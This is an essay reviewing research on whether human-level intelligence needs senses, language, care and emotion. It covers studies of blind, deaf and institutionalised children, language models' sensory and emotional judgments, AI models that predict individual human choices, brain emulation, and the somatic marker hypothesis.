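*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the volume of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent. Blind and deaf people may lack skills that depend on the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far less language than the 200 million words of a typical upbringing.

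Byrnes makes the same argument against a writer who holds that children learn most of a word's meaning through their senses before they learn the word itself. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain, but has not checked the figure. If so, a blind child manages with less than a hundredth of the sensory data a sighted child gets.

The argument is good but proves less than it seems to. By Zimmermann's estimates, the senses other than vision deliver about 1.2 million bits a second. Over the waking hours of twenty years, a blind person would receive

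1.2 × 10⁶ × 4.2 × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ bits,

which is more than twice the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. A deafblind person would receive nearly as much, because most of it comes from touch. On Byrnes's figure, the remainder would be at most about a fifth of the corpus. Either way, people can lose around nine tenths of their sensory data, or more, and keep their general intelligence. Nobody knows whether they could lose the rest.

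A 2025 study, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, also found that touch compensates for sight in how blind people represent concepts. Blind people may be better than sighted people at understanding complicated sentences, according to the review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, possibly because the part of the brain that normally handles vision helps with language instead.

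The evidence on deafblindness is thinner and comes largely from famous individuals. Helen Keller earned a university degree, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Her education began in earnest when she was six, when a teacher moved in with the family and started spelling words into her hand. This gave her a language and someone who used it with her all day, though she still could not see or hear.

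### Growing up without a full language

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, so a deaf child may grow up with very little language of any kind. In Nicaragua this was normal until the late 1970s, when deaf children came together at a school in Managua and began to invent a sign language. Younger children who arrived later made it much richer, adding ways to talk about what people think and know.

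Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the older and younger Nicaraguan signers using a false-belief test, which checks whether someone realises that another person can be mistaken. In the usual version, a child sees an object moved while somebody is out of the room, and has to say where that person will look for it. Most children get this right by age four or five. The signers instead saw a story in pictures and chose one of two endings.

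*False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) explains that only signers who used signs such as "think" and "know" passed the false-belief test, and that all of them belonged to the younger group. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned these signs and did better on the test. This is fairly good evidence that language caused the improvement, since these adults already had decades of experience with other people.

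*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four deaf adults who had never learned a shared language and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. Each opened a matchbox and found a key inside, then predicted what a newcomer would use the matchbox with, earning money for correct predictions. The newcomer would expect matches and so choose a candle or cigarettes, but all four predicted a lock. They also failed a similar test with fake cookies, though they could easily tell what a person across the table was looking at.

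However, hearing adults who had spoken Spanish all their lives also did badly if they had hardly been to school. Only three out of eight passed the matchbox test, and four passed the cookie test. They were farm workers and people who made and sold food, and it is hard to believe that most of them had never noticed that other people make mistakes. Passing probably depends partly on schooling or on being used to tests. Begby, in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, argues that researchers should weigh such results against how people behave in everyday life. Tager-Flusberg adds that toddlers who give the wrong answer often look towards the right place, and that nobody had checked whether the deaf Nicaraguans did too.

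The delay does not seem to come only from the wording of the tests. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports that deaf children with little access to language are delayed even on tests that require almost no language. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 for *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* and found that those who had learned to sign by the age of ten were more likely to pass.

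One result fits less well. In a study described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, young deaf adults took harder tests, such as understanding sarcasm. They did worse than hearing people, and those who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. But few of them had signed from birth, and the tests were probably in writing, which may have put deaf people at a disadvantage.

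### Growing up without a family

The best evidence about care comes from a randomised trial that began in Romania in 2001. Researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest, at an average age of 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that they left out children with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome, then drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family. The other children received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution.

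Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants again at 18. The average IQ was 73 in the foster care group, 65 in the group that received the usual care, and 95 in a comparison group of Romanians who had never lived in an institution. The researchers used a test designed for children because some participants had scored too low for a harder test, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the individual scores.

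Because children were assigned to foster families at random, the placement very probably caused the difference of about nine points. That difference had lasted for nearly 14 years after the programme ended, whereas gains from early help usually fade. The remaining gap of 21 points between the foster children and the comparison group is harder to explain. Children did not enter institutions at random, and those who did enter may have had worse nutrition or care before birth. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that adults who had been adopted from Romanian orphanages by British families as children had abnormal brain structure that partly explained their lower IQ. Some of the harm may therefore be physical.

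Humphreys and colleagues also looked for what had produced the gain. The quality of caregiving in early childhood statistically accounted for 49 per cent of it, and how securely the child was attached to a caregiver accounted for 71 per cent. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Height, weight and head size did not account for the gain, so better food is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers could not rule out that nutrition or better schools contributed.

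The children in the institutions could see and hear throughout. Their surroundings were probably monotonous, but their eyes would have sent their brains roughly as many bits as any other child's. The trial is therefore better evidence against the importance of the amount of sensory input than the abilities of blind people are, because blind people differ from sighted people in many other ways.

### Comparing the losses

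These cases suggest that people lose less when they lack a sense than when they lack language or care. But researchers measured the losses in different ways, with colour questions, false-belief tests and IQ, so they can't be compared on a common scale. Some of the groups were also tiny. The blind adults had language and touch, and most of them presumably had families too. Language and care are hard to separate, because an institution with few adults probably also offers little conversation. In the Bucharest tests, foster care raised verbal comprehension by 11 points, more than any other ability.

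It is also unclear what the importance of care means for a machine, which may need the equivalent of an adult who corrects its mistakes. Humphreys and colleagues suspect that the emotional side of care matters more for later ability, because secure attachment explained so much of the gain. If they are right, a machine that is never frightened might not need such care.

### What text contains about the senses

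Language models learn from more language than any child does, and the simplest have no senses. For the 2023 paper *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Griffiths and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, pitches, consonants, tastes and other sensations were. The answers correlated with people's judgements for every kind of sensation. They even reproduced the colour wheel, which places violet next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the rainbow.

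Text must therefore contain at least as much information about perception as these models extracted from it. The colour result is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the researchers named colours by computer codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could partly calculate from these codes how similar two colours are.

In a later study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. All three gave a book of fairy tales more colours than an instruction manual, and GPT-4 explained one of its estimates by referring to the manuals it had "seen". Individual blind people's answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, and individual sighted people's at 0.72. GPT-4's answers correlated with individual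 people's at about 0.5.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), later published in Nature Human Behaviour, covered far more words. It compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words on 18 scales with people's ratings. Some scales measured emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine, and others measured how much people experience it through each sense or with each part of the body. The table shows the correlations between the models' ratings and people's.

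| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models were worse on the senses and movement. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to its training on images, but admit that the comparison can't isolate the effect of images, since GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways OpenAI had not disclosed.

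The GPT-4 they tested may not have learned from images, because Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained only on text. If both versions learned only from text, better use of text must explain the rise from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, because it found that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. Pictures did not help BabyLM's small models with language tasks either.

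### Knowing and bringing to mind

Newer models give much better ratings, but they still differ from people when they describe a concept freely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and word associations. They checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words.

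The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.37, while the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models were not reliably better, and models from different companies resembled each other more than they resembled people. The words were translated from German, which may have lowered the agreement, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave a similar result, 0.33 compared with 0.91.

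When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on scales such as colour, taste, emotion and morality, the best model's agreement with people was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma models that corresponded to the senses and to social life. Strengthening a pattern made the model write about related things more often.

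The models therefore have much of the knowledge but don't bring it up as people do. Someone who mentions their retirement to a model might hear about pensions and leisure, when a friend would have asked whether they were lonely. But this habit may come from how developers train assistants to answer, and a change in training or a line in the prompt might alter it, so it is weak evidence that a model needs a body or a childhood to understand the words.

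### Acting and answering

Some psychologists think that the comparison of senses and words misses what makes children learn so fast. Caroline Rowland and colleagues in Britain have proposed that children learn language quickly because they act and interact. *Brains over Bots* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes how children crawl towards a new toy, put it in their mouths and point at it, and how each action gives them another chance to learn. Seeing, hearing and touching things at the same moment also helps them work out what a word refers to.

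This would plausibly save data because, as a commenter in Byrnes's discussion points out, people can look for exactly the information they lack and get their own mistakes corrected, while pretraining gives a model text that other people produced for other purposes. For example, a child who calls a cow a dog hears the word "cow" when it is most useful.

The framework brings together existing findings from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and computer science, but it includes no experiment that measures how much faster children learn when they can act. Such an experiment would have to give two groups of children the same speech while preventing one group from exploring or getting answers, which would be unethical. The Bucharest trial comes closest and fits the framework, but foster families changed much more than how often a child got an answer.

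Machines allow cleaner experiments, but the results so far are mixed. Curiosity roughly halved the training that the simulated robots in the Okinawa study needed, while BabyLM's interactive entries did no better than models trained on text without interaction.

The people in Nicaragua who had no shared language had acted and interacted for about thirty years, apparently with normal social lives, but still failed the false-belief tests. Blind children learn to talk even though they cannot see a toy across the room or follow a parent's finger. Hauptman and colleagues mention a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that objects have colours and that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. If interaction is what makes children learn so fast, it must work well enough through voice and touch.

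## How well models predict what people do

Much of what a child learns from other people is what to expect of them. Researchers can try to train a machine to learn the same thing from records of behaviour, then check its predictions against what people go on to do. This is the first sense of modelling, and so far it works better for people in general than for individuals.

### People in general

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It is a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion weights, trained further on choices people made in psychology experiments. The training collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. In one experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines,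 B and C, and wins or loses points. Centaur receives the instructions and everything that has happened so far, including the participant's earlier choices, and assigns a probability to each key the participant might press next.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 per cent. They also tested it on three tasks that were not in its training data. The first replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The second offered three options, whereas similar games in Psych-101 had two options or more than three. The third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out.

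The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular experiments. For each model, it shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made, calculated from the published average penalties.

| Test | Centaur (%) | Llama (%) | Psychologists' model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| New story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
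| Three options | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning | 19 | 15 | none available |

Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It clearly learned something about human behaviour, however strong the argument that no machine can learn it from examples in a realistic time.

Critics doubt that Centaur learned much about the tasks themselves. Because it receives a participant's earlier choices, it could predict later ones well by detecting habits, such as a tendency to press the same key twice. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where its predictions had been best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer J, Centaur still predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on all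 four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of keys, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also suggests that hidden regularities in the data may explain part of its success.

The result with the bare sequence of keys is good evidence that Centaur can predict people without any information about what they are doing. The result with the false instruction shows less, because the participants whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that instruction. If a transcript begins with an order to press J and the person then keeps pressing other keys, a good model should predict that the person will keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does make some use of the task description.

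Chatbots tend to predict what people do less well than the raw models developers make them from. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Models fresh from pretraining predicted these responses better than versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The differences were small, but for instruction-following models they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a version of Llama with further training, improved on the original by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks.

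Models can also predict how opinions differ between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that got the direction of such differences right 84.3 per cent of the time. Its predicted distributions of answers were close enough to the real ones that moving about six respondents in a hundred to a different answer would have made them match. But a statistical model using only demographic information got 76.8 per cent of the directions right, which suggests that much of this accuracy doesn't require a detailed model of individual people.

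### Scoring a simulated person

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then put the transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. The real people and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

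People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked everyone the questions again two weeks later. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and later repeats 81 of her answers. If her simulation matches 69 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 69/81, or about 0.85. The averages in the study were almost the same:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

This score divides the simulations' accuracy by people's own consistency, so it doesn't mean that the simulations were right 85 per cent of the time. A person's consistency is a useful yardstick, but a program could in principle exceed it and score above 1. Suppose that whenever someone is asked a certain question, she says "agree" with a probability of 0.9 and "disagree" otherwise. She will give the same answer on two occasions with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A program that always predicts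 "agree" will be right 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a score of 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10.

Most of the 0.85 also came from information that has little to do with a life story. Random guessing would have scored 0.33, and simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview added the remaining 0.14. With 80 per cent of the transcript removed, the score was still 0.79, so a fairly short conversation provided more than half of that gain.

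### Why averages can be right and individuals wrong

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained a much weaker result at Columbia Business School, reported in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built a "digital twin" of each participant, a simulation based on 500 answers the person had given over nearly two and a half hours. They then ran 19 studies with the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged about 0.2 across the outcomes. Squaring that average suggests that the twins typically accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

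The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but random answers scored 63 per cent, because Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close an answer came to the person's own on the scale. Twins based only on demographic information were about as accurate as those based on all 500 answers. The extra detail improved the correlation, though, and an ordinary machine learning program could match that correlation only after training on the results of about 180 people who had already taken part in the same study.

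Peng and colleagues' correlation measures how well a program predicts which people will give higher answers than others to the same question. This is a harder test than the one Park and colleagues used, which compared predictions with each person's answers across different questions. Some answers are popular with almost everyone, so a program can do fairly well on Park and colleagues' test just by predicting the popular ones.

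A program can also get a group's average right while being wrong about everyone in it. Suppose half of a group rate how much they worry about money at 2 out of 7 and the other half at 6. A program that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right, misses each person by two points and can't tell any of them apart. If pᵢ is the prediction for person i and yᵢ is that person's answer, then

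(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, but (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ| = 2.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first sum but not in the second.

Better personal information can improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers without reducing the error. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model with only their demographics predicts 3 for both. With full information, it predicts 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person.

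The twins' answers were too close to those the model gives with no personal information. On average, they differed from those answers by 17.5 per cent of the scale, and from their human counterparts' answers by 25 per cent. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from asking only eight people.

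Too little variation also makes simulated experiments misleading. Psychologists often express the effect of a treatment as

d = (average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation.

If simulated people vary half as much as real ones, the same difference between averages looks twice as large relative to that variation. A researcher who planned an experiment from such a simulation would recruit too few people.

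### Better predictions from closer evidence

In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues replaced the original language model with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it each person's survey answers as well as the interview, leaving out the questions it had to predict. In a check on 200 participants, the simulations matched the person's answers 73 per cent of the time, while people repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time. The simulations agreed with a model that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time, so, unlike the Columbia twins, they were closer to the person than to the model's usual answers.

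Personal information didn't improve predictions of how people played games for real money, such as one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. This failure matters because most of the other tests measure what people say in a questionnaire, while the games come closer to measuring what they do when their choices cost them money.

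Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the withheld answers correctly 50.4 per cent of the time on average across 29 domains, most of which were questionnaires. Three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent. In the four domains where Chiron had not been trained to make predictions, it scored 39.1 per cent and the best of the other models scored 37.0 per cent. Much of Chiron's advantage therefore seems to come from training on particular questionnaires.

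Other studies from 2026 also found that a general description of a person helps little. Binz and colleagues told models each participant's age, nationality and, where available, clinical diagnosis. This changed prediction quality by at most 0.02 standard deviations, perhaps because the participant's earlier choices in the experiment were already more informative. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Most models predicted similar scores for everyone, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

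Models predict individuals best when they have evidence close to the behaviour being predicted, as with the Princeton models that researchers tuned to each child's own progress. A person's answers about taxes are a good guide to their answer about welfare, but their life story doesn't help much in predicting how much money they will give a stranger. For adult-level AI, the most useful comparison would be with the predictions of a colleague or friend, because ordinary adults often misjudge other people too, and nobody expects a colleague to know someone's opinions as well as that person does.

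### Copying a brain

Interviews and questionnaires capture only a little of what a person has learned. Whole-brain emulation, which nobody is close to achieving for a human, would try to copy all of it by scanning a brain in enough detail to recover its neurons and connections, then simulating them on a computer. If this worked, the copy would keep the effects of the person's upbringing without having to relive it.

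In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A simple simulation based on the diagram correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and make the fly start feeding. In the same year, researchers at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which had required 1,400 terabytes of images. At that resolution, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would require

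1,400 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ terabytes.

A wiring diagram alone would not be enough either. Biologists have had a nematode's since 1986, but it doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, so a copy of someone's brain with the wrong strengths would have the right wiring but little of what that person had learned.

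### The process behind a choice

An emulation would be meant to reproduce the process that leads to a person's choices. A model like Centaur only has to predict the choices, and may do so through a completely different process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur and its data with valuable contributions to the field, but warns against treating prediction as explanation.

Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to generate a possible explanation, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while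 Centaur scored 72.5.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7. The new formula predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion weights, but a psychologist could understand it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method called GeCCo, in which a language model writes readable models of this kind that match or exceed Centaur's results.

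Equally good predictions can therefore come from very different mechanisms, and the score doesn't show which of them, if either, resembles what happens in people's heads. Tests outside the usual range can rule some mechanisms out. Critics have pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and produce reaction times too fast for a person, so it evidently doesn't share the limits that shape human memory and speed. Training on human choices made its internal activity slightly more useful for predicting brain scans, but in a test with people reading sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007, which is very weak evidence of a shared process.

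Researchers can learn even less about feelings from records of choices. One participant may try slot machine B because she is curious about it, and another because he is bored with C. Both choices appear as the same line in the transcript, and a model can predict both correctly without distinguishing between the motives. To separate them, an experimenter would have to change the game so that curiosity and boredom led to different choices.

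## Whether competence needs emotion and whether emotion can be modelled

Curiosity and boredom are emotions in a broad sense, and many people suspect that adult judgement depends on emotion. But the word covers several things. A nurse may recognise emotion in someone else, as when she notices that a patient is frightened. She may use emotion to value her options, as when she shrinks from a risky treatment before she has worked out what is wrong with it. She may also feel fear herself, which may or may not help her do the other two. Competence might require only some of these, and a machine might be capable of only some of them.

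### Recognising what other people feel

Most work with people requires recognising their emotions. A nurse who couldn't tell that a patient was frightened would be bad at her job. On written tests of this ability, language models do better than people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In one question, a man's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the model must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting, and the model must choose from five ways to respond.

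The table shows the average scores of the models and of the people on whom psychologists first tried each test, along with the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Models (%) | People (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an emotion | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Naming a mixture of emotions | 85 | 67 | 20 |
| Choosing the best action in an upsetting situation | 78 | 52 | 25 |
| Handling one's own emotions at work | 86 | 56 | 50 |
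| Handling other people's emotions at work | 75 | 45 | 20 |

The gap partly results from how the tests work. In the test on handling one's own emotions, people pick the two thoughts out of four that they themselves would have, so someone who admits to brooding over a boss's criticism loses marks. People scored only six points better than guessing. A model has no such habit to report, and Schlegel and colleagues describe its task as choosing the correct answers. Those answers come from experts and from psychological theories that were probably in the models' training data.

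Memorised answers can't explain everything ChatGPT-4 did, because it also wrote new questions for all five tests. People judged 88 per cent of its scenarios not to be very similar to any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62 per cent on the old questions and 63 per cent on the new ones. The gap was much larger on some individual tests. People scored 93 per cent on the new questions and 69 on the old in one test, but 47 on the new and 68 on the old in another.

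The tests also describe in words what a person would normally have to see or hear. For example, one question describes a woman at a concert who closes her eyes and whose heart beats faster. Schlegel and colleagues left out a subtest on recognising emotion without words, although they cite research in which other programs match people at recognising emotion from video and sound. The tests also make it obvious that emotion is the topic, whereas in free descriptions models mention feelings less often than people do. Models clearly have the knowledge this part of adult competence requires, but they may not regularly use it unprompted.

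### Intelligent people who decide badly

The best evidence that judgement depends on emotion comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes EVR, a responsible man who had an operation for a brain tumour at 35. Afterwards he did as well as before, or better than most people, on nearly all the standard tests of intelligence, language and attention. But he became too unreliable to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, and his long marriage ended. He soon had a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and eventually he had to move in with his parents.

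Ordinary tests could not detect what was wrong with such patients, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, designed a card game that could. In the Iowa gambling task, a player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, and every card in the other two wins $50. Some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the losses come to $1,250 in a $100 deck and $250 in a $50 deck, so the net results are

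10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250 and 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250.

A player who took every card from the $100 decks would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan. Players don't know any of this, or when the game will end, and the losses are too irregular to track exactly.

Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage keep going back to the $100 decks. In a 1997 version, the researchers also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Both groups sweated more after winning or losing, but only the healthy players also began to sweat slightly in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck.

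The neurologist Antonio Damasio had proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain such patients. On this account, experience links a possible choice with a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach. When the person considers the choice again, the reaction returns and works as an alarm or an incentive, whether or not the person is aware of it. The brain can also represent the reaction without producing it in the body, which Damasio calls an "as-if loop".

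### What the players knew

Damasio's team had reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks before they knew which ones were good, as if bodily signals had guided them. To find out what players knew, the team had asked them to say everything they knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such vague questions missed much of what players knew. After the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that, they asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

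Most students favoured one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far, from the first round of questions onwards. Nearly everyone who chose well could say which decks were better, and most gave estimates that justified the choice. The students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 students answered the original vague questions, and their results matched those of Damasio's team, so the difference between the two studies came from the questions.

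Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory concerns an emotional signal that helps people act on what they know, and had never depended on players being unaware of the good strategy. Several of their patients had worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured sweating, so their experiment could not explain these choices.

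Maia and McClelland (2005) offer another explanation. The order of the cards makes the $100 decks look better at the beginning, so a player has to give up a preference that has been winning money. When Fellows and Farah changed the order to remove that early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing a preference once the rewards change. Maia and McClelland also point out that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, which helps to select actions. A signal about value could take that route without going through the body. They argue that none of the evidence requires the somatic marker hypothesis, though they do not say it is false.

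Measurements of sweating have since given the hypothesis modest support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success in the game, so sweating accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in players' success. Results for sweating after the choice are inconsistent. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two experiments, and players sweated more after losses in one and more after gains in the other.

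Other experiments suggest that these patients have a wider problem judging what things are worth. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Others had inconsistent preferences, choosing X over Y and Y over Z but not reliably X over Z. In a study of 344 people with brain damage, poor results in the gambling task were most closely associated with damage to the ventromedial region, while those in tests of planning and control were associated with damage elsewhere.

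The patients are therefore good evidence that an adult needs a working way of valuing options, which standard intelligence tests hardly measure, but weak evidence that valuing has to involve a bodily reaction. Bechara and colleagues also note that in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

### Emotion as a value function

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, recalled reading about a similar patient, a man who had lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he needed hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Drawing a lesson for AI, Sutskever suggested that emotions are "some kind of a value function thing" that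 evolution built into people and that makes them effective in the world.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the injury may have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions, and that a person with no emotion could hardly function. The clinical evidence supports this caution. Ventromedial damage typically causes irritability, so these patients have not lost all emotion.

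In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards. The value of a situation s is the total reward the learner can expect from then on,

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each later step. The discount g is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A learner doesn't know the true values, so it starts with guesses and corrects them as it goes. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it changes its estimate by

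change in V(s) = a · [r + g·V(s′) − V(s)].

The part in brackets is the difference between how good things look now and how good they looked a moment ago. The learning rate, a, sets how far the estimate moves in response.

Suppose a machine is learning to make a soup that takes an hour. It knows from earlier dinners that nobody eats soup with burnt garlic, so it values burnt garlic at −1. It has never left garlic unattended before, and values that at 0. This time it does, and after five minutes the garlic burns. There is no reward yet, so r is 0. With g = 1 and a = 0.5, the change is

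0.5 × [0 + (−1) − 0] = −0.5.

The machine's value for leaving garlic unattended is now −0.5, and it can throw the garlic away and start again. If the same thing happens once more, the value falls to −0.75. The two lessons take ten minutes. A machine without a value function would have to finish both soups and serve them, which would take two hours. Its only information would then be that both dinners had failed, and it would need many more dinners to identify whether the garlic, the salt or something else was the cause.

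Sutskever describes the training of current reasoning models in much the same way. A model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem before a program grades the answer, and training then applies that one grade to every step. By contrast, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

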